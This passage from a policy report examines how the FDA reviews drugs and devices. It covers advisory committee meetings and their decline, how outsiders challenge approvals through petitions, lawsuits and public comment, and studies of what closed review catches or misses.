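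Staff of two House committees investigated FDA's dealings with Biogen and called them atypical in a December 2022 report. They found at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between FDA and the company in the year from July 2019, but could not establish the full number because FDA had not kept proper records. They also criticised the months of joint work on the briefing document, which they said did not adequately represent the disagreement inside FDA. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would give up the drug.

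The meeting did not stop FDA from approving the drug, but it gave critics plenty of evidence to cite. Before the approval, anyone could read the statistician's objections and watch ten experts reject the main trial. The public learned much later, from Congress, how closely FDA and Biogen had worked together. A committee meeting can expose weak evidence, but it reveals little about how the agency and the sponsor behaved in private.

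### The decline in 2025

Committees met even less often after the change of administration in January 2025. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings that year, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA went against three of the seven votes, or 43 percent, compared with 16 percent from 2020 to 2024. It approved Zusduri, for bladder cancer, and Blenrep, for multiple myeloma, after negative votes, and rejected SI-6603, an injection for slipped discs, after a positive one.

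Seven meetings are too few to show that FDA had become more willing to overrule its advisers. If its underlying rate of disagreement had stayed at 16 percent, it would still disagree with them in three or more of seven cases about 9 percent of the time by chance. A 95 percent confidence interval for three out of seven runs from about 10 to 82 percent. The committee opposed Zusduri by five votes to four, so if one member had switched sides, FDA would have disagreed with its advisers in two of the seven cases, or 29 percent.

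The cases may also have been harder than usual. FDA picks which drugs go to a committee, and if it holds fewer meetings, it may reserve them for the applications experts are most likely to disagree on. A count of yes and no votes also misses compromises. FDA approved Blenrep for a narrower group of patients than its maker had requested, partly because of the committee's doubts.

The fall in the number of meetings is better established. Jefferies counted an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. Its figures can't be joined to Daval's, because it found five meetings in 2020 and Daval's team found 18, but both show a decline. All seven meetings in 2025 took place before August. At the last, in July, advisers voted 10 to 1 that two companies had not shown that Rexulti, an antipsychotic, worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The FDA rejected the companies' application in September. Its next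 meeting on a drug came nine months after the July one, although its vaccine advisers met in between to choose strains for seasonal vaccines.

### Camizestrant

FDA ended the gap on 30 April 2026, when its cancer committee considered two AstraZeneca drugs. In the afternoon, members voted 7 to 1 in favor of a new use of Truqap in prostate cancer. Camizestrant, which they considered that morning, raised a question that FDA had not faced before.

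Many patients with advanced breast cancer take an aromatase inhibitor, which lowers their oestrogen, and a second drug that slows the growth of cancer cells. Some tumours develop a mutation in the ESR1 gene that lets them resist the aromatase inhibitor. Doctors normally change the treatment when scans show that the cancer has grown. In AstraZeneca's trial, doctors repeatedly tested patients' blood for the mutation. They replaced the aromatase inhibitor with camizestrant in half the patients who had it, before scans showed any growth. Those patients went about 16 months before their disease worsened, compared with about 9 months for those who did not switch.

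That result did not show whether patients were better off, because those who stayed on the old treatment could still switch to something else once scans showed growth and might live just as long. FDA asked the committee whether switching early gave patients a clinically meaningful benefit, and members voted 6 to 3 that it did not.

Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended, told BioSpace that the panel had become "really fixated" on the lack of a survival benefit, although the FDA and AstraZeneca had explained that the trial was too small to detect one. Singh would have voted yes, as the acting chair did. She agreed that the application needed a meeting but thought a broader discussion of how to test early switching would have been more useful than a verdict on one drug.

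The FDA then asked AstraZeneca for more analyses and extended its own deadline to review them, according to AstraZeneca's *US FDA decision date on camizestrant extended* (2026). The analyses included data on whether mutated tumour DNA disappeared from patients' blood and how those patients did later. The company planned to present these data at a cancer conference on 2 June, so outsiders would see some of the new evidence, though the committee had voted without it.

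On 4 September, FDA (2026) granted camizestrant accelerated approval under the name Etcamah. It acknowledged that nobody had yet confirmed that switching early, rather than when the disease progressed, gave patients a meaningful benefit, and it required further studies. FDA accepted much of the committee majority's doubt about the evidence and disagreed mainly about whether patients should have the drug while researchers resolved it. A simple count would still record this as another approval against the committee's advice.

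At least one more committee considered drugs in 2026. It met in July to discuss ingredients for pharmacies, not a company's application for approval.

### Whether the meetings are worth the work

FDA leaders had questioned the meetings before the gap began. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, said he would like to stop holding them for individual drugs. He called them redundant and said they took "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He later appeared to soften this, and he resigned in November during an investigation into his conduct. Jefferies nevertheless attributed the lack of new meetings mostly to an FDA decision that September to phase them out for individual applications.

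Another FDA official complained that too many members did not do their homework (Sutter, 2026, *US FDA Official Lists Adcomm Grievances, Then An ODAC Is Scheduled*). The complaint is plausible, because members are busy specialists who must absorb long technical documents for a single day's work. But the FDA caused some of the problem itself. A source inside the agency told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer meeting in May 2025. Kristina Capiak, a consultant, told BioSpace that tighter limits on people with industry ties might also have reduced the expertise available.

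Tidmarsh's argument that meetings are redundant is strongest if their only purpose is to help FDA decide. Reviewers have already spent months with the data, and FDA usually agrees with the committee's vote. But McCaughan (2026), in *US FDA's Push For Greater Transparency*, pointed out that meetings also let FDA be more open about its concerns while it is still reviewing an application. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, said that people who later think FDA made the wrong decision can often go back to the committee's transcript. Published rejection letters cannot replace the meetings, because FDA sends them only after it decides, and only for drugs it turns down.

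Some reformers would keep the meetings but drop the vote, so that members could discuss a problem without having to reduce it to yes or no. Others defended the vote at an FDA listening session, and AgencyIQ's *What we heard at FDA's listening session on advisory committee processes* quotes one who said that reviewers need a clear answer. Outsiders benefit from a clear answer too, because without a vote FDA could more easily claim that its advisers had supported whatever it decided. It could have explained away the aducanumab meeting much more easily, for example.

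### Expert panels and peptides

In the summer of 2025, FDA tried another format, which it called expert panels. One discussed the use of SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, during pregnancy, and another discussed hormone therapy for menopause. The speakers gave individual opinions and did not vote. Because FDA did not treat the panels as advisory committees, it could choose the speakers without the usual committee procedures and did not have to give the public the hour guaranteed at committee meetings.

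Medical experts and others who follow FDA called the panels one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, president of the non-profit National Center for Health Research, told BioSpace that FDA did not seem to want "any real difference of opinion". A public meeting is not a useful check on FDA if FDA has invited mainly people who agree with it. In November 2025 FDA moved to remove the most prominent warnings from hormone treatments for menopause, as most speakers on that panel had wanted.

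A properly constituted committee can also be less cautious than FDA's scientists. In July 2026 the Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee met to advise on whether compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients, should be allowed to use seven peptides. Wellness influencers promote these short chains of amino acids for purposes such as healing wounds and losing weight, but no company had approval to sell them. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. supported wider access.

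FDA staff urged caution because of large gaps in the data. The agency had restricted four of the seven peptides three years earlier over safety concerns. The week before the meeting, staff also raised concerns inside the agency about conflicts of interest, Craven reported. According to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026), panel members still backed those four by narrow majorities. By the end of the meeting, they had backed six of the seven.

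To add the six peptides to its list of permitted ingredients, FDA would have to issue a regulation, normally after notice and comment. Without waiting for a regulation, the Department of Health and Human Services announced on 30 October that it did not intend to act against pharmacies or doctors who compounded the peptides under certain conditions, such as reporting serious side effects. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, suggests that the department knew objections from FDA's scientists might delay or prevent a regulation. The public had two weeks to comment on the policy, which the department can change or withdraw at any time.

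## How outsiders can contest an approval without a comment period

The FDA sends so few drugs to advisory committees that people who doubt an approval usually have to object in some other way. They can petition the agency, and some can sue it. On a few matters, they can also comment before the FDA decides.

| Route | Who may use it | When | What they can see | What FDA must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
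| Citizen petition | Any interested person | At any time | Whatever is already public | Respond within 180 days, if only tentatively |
| Petition that could delay a generic drug | Any interested person who makes certain disclosures | Before FDA approves the generic | Very little about the generic's application | Decide within 150 days |
| Review of a device approval | Any interested person | Within 30 days of the approval notice | FDA's summary of safety and effectiveness | Grant a hearing or expert review, unless it finds no good cause |
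| Lawsuit | Someone with a concrete injury | After FDA's final decision | The record FDA gives the court, some of it under seal | Defend its decision |
| Comment on a modified-risk tobacco application | Anyone | Before FDA decides | The application, with redactions | Take the comments into account |
| Comment on draft guidance | Anyone | Before FDA finishes the guidance, and afterwards | The full draft | Consider the comments |

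### Citizen petitions

The eCFR's *Initiation of administrative proceedings* lets any interested person ask the Commissioner to issue, amend or revoke an order, or to take or refrain from any other administrative action. Dickos and Butler say that almost anyone can petition FDA about almost anything. A cardiologist could ask it to strengthen the warning on a heart drug, require another trial or start withdrawing the approval. She has to present her evidence, including any she knows of that counts against her request. FDA puts the petition in a public docket, where the drug's maker and anyone else can comment.

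FDA must respond to the petition within 180 days. It can grant the petition, deny it, dismiss it as moot or send a tentative response explaining why it hasn't decided, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. A tentative response meets the deadline, and FDA can then take years to decide.

A petitioner who wants an approval withdrawn has to persuade FDA to reopen its decision, usually without patient-level data. Petitioners are in a better position when they can produce the evidence themselves. Valisure, an online pharmacy that tested the medicines it sold, needed only tablets that anyone could buy to find a probable carcinogen in the heartburn drug ranitidine, best known as Zantac. In September 2019 it petitioned FDA to recall the drug. FDA objected that Valisure's test had heated the drug and created some of the chemical, but further testing showed that the chemical also built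 up in storage. In April 2020 FDA asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine.

By contrast, FDA refused a March 2019 petition from anti-abortion medical groups to restore earlier restrictions on mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies. FDA had approved the drug in 2000 with special restrictions and relaxed them in 2016. It extended use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten, let nurse practitioners prescribe the drug and reduced the required visits from three to one. FDA's refusal was a detailed 40-page letter, according to *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine v. FDA*, a page by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

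FDA sent that letter in December 2021, almost 33 months after the groups petitioned. By then it had also stopped enforcing the requirement for an in-person visit. FDA had taken from 2002 until 2016 to answer an earlier petition against the original approval. The groups did get a fuller reply than most people who comment on a regulation, but doctors had already been prescribing the drug under the disputed rules for more than five years.

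### Petitions against generic drugs

Some companies have petitioned FDA mainly to delay a competitor. A brand-name drug with American sales of $1 billion a year brings in about $2.7 million a day. If a petition delayed the first generic copy by 150 days, the company would sell about $410 million of the drug during the delay, much of which it might otherwise have lost.

Congress limited this tactic in 2007. According to CustomsMobile's *Citizen petitions and petitions for stay of action*, the limits cover petitions that could delay approval of a generic drug or of certain other applications that rely partly on earlier products. FDA may not delay an approval because of such a petition unless doing so is necessary to protect public health. It can immediately deny a petition that is mainly meant to cause delay and does not on its face raise a valid scientific or regulatory issue.

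The petitioner must also certify when it learned of the information it relies on and who is paying for the petition. A law firm filing an ordinary petition can keep its client's name secret, as one did in April 2026 when it challenged the release of rejection letters.

FDA has 150 days to decide these petitions and cannot extend the deadline. If it misses it, the law treats the petition as finally decided, so the petitioner can go to court. A company trying to block a generic therefore gets a firmer deadline than a doctor who petitions about a drug's side effects.

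### Review of a device approval

Outsiders have a stronger right to challenge the approval of a high-risk device than of a drug. Section 360e of the U.S. Code lets any interested person ask FDA to review its approval order, whereas the drug statute lets only the applicant appeal. The person can request either a formal hearing or a review by an independent expert committee. FDA must agree unless it finds the request lacks good cause.

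FDA handles the request as a petition for reconsideration. It normally rejects a petition that arrives more than 30 days after the decision, according to the rule on CustomsMobile. For a device approval, FDA counts the 30 days from when it posts the notice online.

An engineer who suspects a heart valve will crack could look for weaknesses in the tests using the published summary. But she would have only a month to find a genuine factual dispute and gather supporting data, without the sponsor's full results. Hospitals could use the valve in the meantime, because her request would not suspend the approval.

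### Who can sue

FDA's regulations generally require people to petition the agency before they sue. The anti-abortion groups had petitioned, and in November 2022 they and several doctors sued in Texas over the approval of mifepristone. The following April a federal judge in effect ordered the drug off the market, more than 22 years after its approval, but the Supreme Court put his order on hold. Schmitt and Malecha (2025) call the lawsuit an unprecedented way to bring a drug approval before a court. They also criticise the plaintiffs' ability to choose their judge when it was doubtful that the plaintiffs had the right to sue.

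Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a personal stake in the outcome. She must show that she has suffered an injury or probably will, that the defendant probably caused it, and that the court could probably remedy it. A company can easily meet this test when FDA refuses to approve its drug. An outsider who objects to a drug's approval has to explain how FDA's decision injured her, even though doctors and patients made their own choices between the approval and the injury.

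In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the doctors and groups lacked standing. They neither prescribed nor used mifepristone, and the Court rejected every injury they claimed (*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, 2024, official summary on Justia). The doctors feared that treating patients with complications would force them to take part in abortions against their conscience. But federal law already let them refuse, and they could not identify any doctor who had been forced to take part since 2000.

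The doctors also said that treating these patients would take time from others and might raise the doctors' own insurance costs. The Court found this too speculative. It added that doctors have never been able to challenge looser safety rules just because more injured people might come to them for treatment.

The medical groups argued that they had standing because they had spent money on their own studies and on petitions to FDA. The Court replied that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". A petitioner is therefore entitled to an answer from FDA, but not necessarily to court review of it.

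The plaintiffs' supporters argued that if these doctors could not sue, perhaps nobody could. The Court was willing to accept that result. *What's it to you?* (2024), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, attributes the ruling to the separation of powers, under which courts leave general complaints about policy to the elected branches. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that objectors could take their concerns to the FDA, the President and Congress, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court rejects challenge to medication abortion drug* (2024).

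Strict standing rules keep committed opponents of a drug from asking a sympathetic judge to overrule FDA's scientists. They also make court review lopsided, because some parties can sue more easily than others. A rival company can often challenge an approval because courts count lost sales as an injury, and doctors who prescribe a drug can challenge the restrictions on it. In October 2025 a federal court in Hawaii ruled that FDA had not adequately explained why it kept some restrictions on mifepristone, according to *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026), a brief by the health policy research organisation KFF.

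People who want FDA to be stricter have more trouble. Even a patient harmed by a drug may lack standing to seek its withdrawal, since she can avoid further harm by not taking it. She may be able to sue the manufacturer for compensation, but that would not reverse the approval.

### Mifepristone after 2024

Several states have since tried to show the kind of injury the doctors could not. Louisiana sued in October 2025 over FDA's 2023 decision to permanently drop the in-person dispensing requirement for mifepristone. The decision let prescribers and pharmacies mail the drug, which the state said undermined its abortion ban. Louisiana also identified $92,000 in Medicaid costs for emergency care for two women who had taken mifepristone from out of state.

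KFF reports that a district judge found Louisiana had standing but paused the case in April 2026 so that the FDA could finish a new safety review. On 1 May, a Fifth Circuit panel required in-person dispensing of mifepristone nationwide during the appeal. The Supreme Court blocked that order on 14 May, and the case went back to the Fifth Circuit, according to KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged* (2026). Scientific American's *U.S. Supreme Court allows access to mifepristone by mail* notes that only Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

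FDA and the drug's manufacturers argue that Louisiana's theory of standing has no clear limit. If two hospital bills are enough to sue, they say, a state could challenge almost any federal policy that sends someone to hospital at its expense, such as a higher speed limit. Judges seemed receptive to this argument at a Fifth Circuit hearing on 9 September. Judge Stephen Higginson counted "six different steps" in Louisiana's argument, according to Talking Points Memo's *Appeals Court Skeptical That Louisiana Can Sue FDA Over Mifepristone*. He was also frustrated that FDA's lawyer disputed only Louisiana's standing and would not say whether the agency's decision was sound.

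The drug's opponents have made more progress through political pressure. FDA announced its review in September 2025 after pressure from anti-abortion groups and state attorneys general. In October 2026 it told the court that it would finish a safety study by mid-December, report by March 2027, and then decide whether to change the restrictions. It was also considering several petitions, according to CBS News' *FDA's abortion pill safety review continuing into next year angers abortion rights*. Law360's *3 Things To Know* reports that a federal judge in Texas has paused a separate challenge to the approval until the review ends.

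FDA's leaders can reopen an old decision when they choose, even if no court could make them. Strict standing rules reduce a drug company's risk from lawsuits, but not its risk from a change of administration.

### Public comment on a tobacco application

Congress has required FDA to take public comments on one kind of individual application. Since 2009, a company has needed an FDA order before it can market a tobacco product as less harmful than others, or as exposing people to less of a harmful substance. The U.S. Code's *Modified risk tobacco products* requires FDA to publish each application, except for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and to ask for comments. FDA must also refer each application to a scientific advisory committee and consider the public's comments and data, though the statute does not require it to answer each one.

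The licensing decision is still an order, like a drug approval, so Congress can require public comment on it without turning it into rulemaking.

Philip Morris Products used this process in December 2016 to apply for IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. FDA posted the first documents in May 2017 and invited comments until 12 December. Because the files were so large, it released them in batches and promised at least 30 days for comment after the last batch, according to the Federal Register's *Modified Risk Tobacco Product Applications* (2017). The docket received 248 comments.

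FDA was slow to publish the evidence. The company sent FDA 32 gigabytes of study reports and data in May 2017, but the agency didn't post them until February 2018, about a month after the advisory committee met. Before the meeting, Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2018) complained that the public record was incomplete and that some of it had been available only briefly.

People were still commenting in February 2020, when Lempert, Kim and colleagues (2020) argued in *FDA should not authorize Philip Morris International to market IQOS with claims* that FDA should reject both of the company's claims, that IQOS lowers risk and that it lowers exposure. On 7 July 2020 FDA let the company say that smokers who switch completely to IQOS significantly reduce their exposure to harmful chemicals, but not that switching reduces the risk of disease. FDA's advisers had also doubted the disease claim, so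 the comments may not have changed FDA's decision.

The process took about 43 months, compared with FDA's goal of roughly a year for a standard new drug application. Public comment was probably not the main cause of the delay. The company sent about 30 amendments between January 2017 and October 2018, many of them answering FDA's questions, according to FDA's *Philip Morris Products S.A. Modified Risk Tobacco Product (MRTP) Applications*. FDA would have had to review these in a closed process too. But it also had to redact and post them, which took staff time and left the public reading a file that kept changing.

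FDA had more experience by the time the company applied to renew the order, but the timing was still awkward for the public. FDA accepted the renewal applications for review in May 2024 but did not post a large set of documents until 25 September 2025, twelve days before the committee met. Comments closed on 8 December, 19 months after the review began. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2025) submitted a joint comment with the American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups three days before the deadline.

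Despite these delays, outsiders could read human studies of IQOS before FDA decided. FDA would have kept similar studies of a new drug confidential. But the public process covered only what the company could claim about IQOS. FDA had already allowed IQOS to be sold in April 2019, under a separate application that it did not have to open for comment.

### Draft guidance

People can also try to influence the standards that FDA will apply to later drugs. FDA publishes its most important guidance in draft and considers public comments before issuing the final version. It can skip this step when prior comment isn't feasible or appropriate, but people can still comment afterwards. Guidance does not legally bind FDA or companies, but sponsors usually follow it because it describes what reviewers expect.

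In September 2023, the FDA asked for comments on draft guidance about when a single trial, with confirmatory evidence, is enough to show that a drug works. A statistician could use just the draft and published research to argue that the FDA should require two trials more often.

Some disputes about individual drugs are partly disputes about such general standards. The dispute over Biogen's aducanumab depended in large part on whether removing amyloid from the brain was a good enough sign that patients would benefit. FDA could have asked for public comment on that question in draft guidance before it had to decide on the drug. But comments on guidance don't help when the problem lies in one company's unpublished data.

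## How well closed review performs

Outsiders can do little to correct FDA before it approves a drug, so patients depend heavily on the quality of its own reviews. Researchers have useful evidence on whether FDA's reviewers catch sponsors' errors. They have very little on whether secrecy causes FDA's own errors or whether public comment would have prevented them, because the drugs they studied all went through much the same confidential process.

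### What reviewers catch

Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, followed 302 new molecular entities that sponsors first submitted to FDA's drug centre between October 2000 and September 2012. They read FDA's letters and reviews to find out why applications failed. FDA approved 151 of the drugs (50 percent) in the first round. By mid-2013 it had approved another 71 after the sponsors resubmitted, for a total of 222 (74 percent). For those 71, the median wait after the first refusal was 435 days.

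Many of the 151 failures had basic causes. In 24 cases the sponsor had not settled on a suitable dose. In 20, the trials measured something that did not clearly matter to patients, or measured it too early. Another 20 drugs beat a placebo but did not seem to work well enough compared with existing treatments. In the trials of 11 drugs, patients taking the new drug had higher death rates, and the FDA approved none of these drugs during the study period. It held up 23 others only because of manufacturing or labelling problems.

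Sponsors could often fix safety problems but had more trouble showing that a doubtful drug worked. The FDA eventually approved 24 of the 39 drugs with only safety deficiencies (62 percent) and 15 of the 48 with only efficacy deficiencies (31 percent). Safety problems may be easier to fix because a warning label can make a known risk acceptable.

The study's main weakness is that FDA staff were judging their own agency's work. They decided by consensus which deficiencies mattered, and nobody outside FDA checked whether the refusals were right. When FDA refused a drug and then approved it on the second attempt, the refusal may have produced evidence that doctors needed, or it may have kept a good drug from patients for 14 months. The sample also leaves out biological products, as well as the weakest drug applications, because FDA refuses to file them. Chahal and colleagues found that FDA had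 refused to file 73 of 1,180 new drug applications, or about 6 percent.

First-round approval seems to have become more common. In Sacks's sample, FDA approved 68 percent of priority applications and 40 percent of standard ones in the first round. FDA's preliminary figures for fiscal year 2024 were 76 and 68 percent, respectively, though they may cover a different mix of products. Sponsors may be submitting better applications, or FDA may have become easier to satisfy, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

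A 2008 study of antidepressants gives better evidence of what reviewers catch, because it compares their conclusions with what other scientists could read. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues looked up every placebo-controlled trial in the FDA's reviews of 12 approved antidepressants, then searched medical journals for the same trials.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
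|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 percent) appeared positive. FDA's reviewers knew of 74 trials and considered only about half of them positive. The missing results also made the drugs look stronger than they were. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses Turner's data, the estimated effects are 10 to 41 percent smaller in FDA's data than in the published articles, depending on the drug.

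*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA again considered half of them positive. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, a much larger share than in the earlier trials. The published articles still exaggerated the drugs' effect, but by about half as much as before.

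Turner's team took FDA's judgement as the standard, so they could not test whether FDA was right. They also studied only one class of drugs, and only approved ones. FDA had approved all 12 of the older antidepressants despite the failed trials, since two convincing trials can be enough. Ioannidis (2008), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, treated the same results as a reason to question how well the drugs work.

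Even so, FDA's reviewers had a more accurate picture than journal readers did, because sponsors must report all their trials to FDA, including the failures. FDA would still get those reports if it published the whole file. Confidentiality hurt doctors, who were prescribing from an incomplete literature.

### Safety problems after approval

Some harms become known only after a drug goes on sale. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked, for a median of 11.7 years, the 222 new drugs and biological products that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA's public safety communications, and found at least one such event for 71 of the products, or 32 percent. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017)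 reported that the 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only three withdrawals.

FDA did not necessarily make a mistake on a third of these products. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies FDA, and his co-author Michael Ting argued that a withdrawal is not necessarily a regulatory error if nobody could have detected the harm during the review, according to *When Public Health Goes Wrong*. Often nobody could have, because trials are small and short. Most of the main trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's report on Downing's study. If a drug caused liver failure in one patient in 5,000, a trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have only about an 18 percent chance of producing even one case, and reviewers might reasonably put a single case down to bad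 luck.

The count can also make a careful agency look worse than a careless one, because FDA decides when to issue a warning, and harms it never notices do not appear in the data.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* gives more recent figures for cancer drugs. FDA granted accelerated approval to 52 new cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 and later took some safety action on 36 of them (69 percent). Most of those actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, and Downing's team did not count such additions. At most 12 of the drugs (23 percent) had a new boxed warning, a safety communication or a withdrawal.

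Congress tried to improve monitoring in 2007 by letting FDA require more studies and label changes after approval. A later analysis of 560 drugs found no significant overall change in how soon FDA took its first safety action, although some kinds of action came earlier, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. The result is hard to interpret because better monitoring would make the first action come earlier, while safer drugs would make it come later.

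Recalls are the usual measure of how well device review works. A 2011 study by Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most dangerous. Of the recalled devices, 21 (19 percent) had gone through premarket approval and 80 (71 percent) had reached the market by the lighter, substantial-equivalence route. Because far more devices take the lighter route, these figures are only limited evidence that full review prevents dangerous failures.

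Dubin and colleagues allowed for that in a 2021 *JAMA Network Open* study of devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017. Companies had recalled about 27 percent of those with premarket approval and about 11 percent of those on the lighter route. The higher rate doesn't show that full review makes devices worse either, because FDA reserves it for the riskiest products, and a fault in a heart valve is more likely to lead to a recall than a fault in a thermometer. Many recalls also concern a bad batch or a later change to the product, which reviewers could not have seen in the original application.

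### Approvals close to the deadline

In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs FDA approved shortly before its user-fee deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published a correction. In the corrected figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs FDA approved near a deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The original figures were 14 and 3 percent.

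Those percentages come to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few mistakes can change the rates substantially. If Carpenter had wrongly counted four of the 13, the near-deadline rate would fall from 15 percent to about 10. He admitted that his team had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many too.

FDA said it could not reproduce the original results. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the drug centre, said FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Only 28 percent of Carpenter's revised sample fell into the near-deadline group, so FDA and Carpenter were probably counting differently. Janet Woodcock, then head of the drug centre, told reporters that "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready", according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines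 may impact drug safety*. The near-deadline approvals included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data from a longer period and more measures of harm, including safety alerts. They again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more problems. They suggested this happens because a missed deadline is immediately visible and may lead Congress to cut FDA's resources, while the consequences of a poor decision are uncertain and may take years to appear. They suspected that reviewers were cutting short the last stage of the review, when they settle the label and decide how doctors should manage the drug's risks.

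Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longer over drugs with worrying data, so those drugs would reach the deadline more often and cause more problems even without time pressure. Carpenter's group tried to reduce this problem by statistically matching similar drugs, but they could match only on characteristics they had recorded. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the group had left out obvious confounding factors and used data with clear errors. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer.

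Downing and colleagues found the association too. Products that FDA approved near a deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of others (95 percent confidence interval, 1.19 to 3.05). But products that FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, so speed itself does not seem to be the problem. FDA may move fastest on the easy cases. The 2026 review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* still calls the link between deadlines and poorer decisions only a potential one.

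The dispute over deadline pressure matters more now that the FDA has lost many reviewers but kept the same review-time goals. If the pressure does harm decisions, it should do more harm when fewer people share the work. Researchers won't know soon whether it has, because the median time from approval to the first safety event in Downing's study was 4.2 years.

### Industry money and slow approvals

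The argument about deadlines is part of a larger argument about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) accepts that user fees give FDA the resources it needs for reviews, but objects that FDA must regularly submit its budgets to the companies that pay the fees, which risks giving those companies leverage. It also criticises the movement of staff between FDA and industry.

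FDA turned down half the applications in Sacks's study the first time, though all of them arrived after user fees began. That does not fit the crudest version of the capture theory. Subtler influence is more plausible, such as reviewers coming to see a sponsor they meet constantly as a partner, which critics thought had happened with aducanumab.

None of the studies described here isolates the effect of the fees. Even if Carpenter is right, the deadline studies are evidence only about deadlines. Congress could fund reviews from taxes and keep the same deadlines, in which case the pressure would remain, or it could keep the fees and relax the deadlines.

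Other critics think FDA is too cautious. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that strict standards can deprive patients of helpful drugs and discourage companies from developing more, though it acknowledges that lax standards would let dangerous or useless drugs through. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, delaying it by 14 months, the median delay in Sacks's study, would lead to about 1,200 deaths. The people who died would seldom know that an unapproved drug might have helped them. Victims of a bad drug are much easier to identify, so FDA's leaders have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a good one.

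The calculation assumes that FDA should have approved the drug the first time. Nobody can know that for most of the drugs it delayed, because often only the extra data showed that the drug was worth approving. FDA also approved priority drugs in the first round more often than other drugs, and delaying priority drugs would do the most harm.

*An FDA Report Card*, which Tabarrok and colleagues wrote for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, offers evidence that some delay is avoidable. They examined nearly 200 products launched from 2004 to 2012 and found that some of FDA's 12 review divisions were much faster than others. If the slower divisions could copy the faster ones without missing more problems, patients would benefit. But the divisions do different work, and the risk they can accept depends on the disease. Sacks and colleagues found that FDA approved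 72 percent of cancer drugs in the first round, but only 31 percent of lung and allergy drugs.

Accelerated approval is the FDA's main compromise between speed and certainty. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* defends it by arguing that later studies confirm a benefit in the vast majority of cases, and treats the drugs that fail as an expected result of faster access. Carpenter's group similarly accepted that deadlines might do more good than harm if they brought useful drugs to patients sooner. People who agree on the error rates can still disagree about how many bad approvals to accept in exchange for approving good drugs earlier.

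### Secrecy and public comment

No published study appears to have tested whether secrecy makes the FDA's decisions worse. Turner's work shows that secrecy kept doctors from learning what the FDA knew, which is a serious harm but not an error in the FDA's review. The studies of later safety problems cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effects of small trials, deadlines and risky products.

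Europe and Canada publish more trial data than the United States, but only after the regulator has decided, so their experience cannot show whether openness beforehand improves the decision. Researchers could compare drugs that went to an advisory committee with drugs that didn't, but FDA tends to send committees the difficult ones. A worse safety record for those drugs would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of a public meeting.

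Secrecy probably adds to sponsors' errors, because companies cannot easily learn from refusals that the FDA keeps confidential. Sacks's team thought that many of the failures over doses and trial measures were preventable, and that understanding past failures would help companies plan better trials.

There also seems to be no study of whether public comment would have caught the errors that FDA's reviewers missed. Comments could help when reviewers overlooked warning signs in the data or gave them too little weight, but not when a harm was too rare to appear in the trials. Downing's team did not sort their 123 safety events in this way, so their study doesn't show how many were avoidable.

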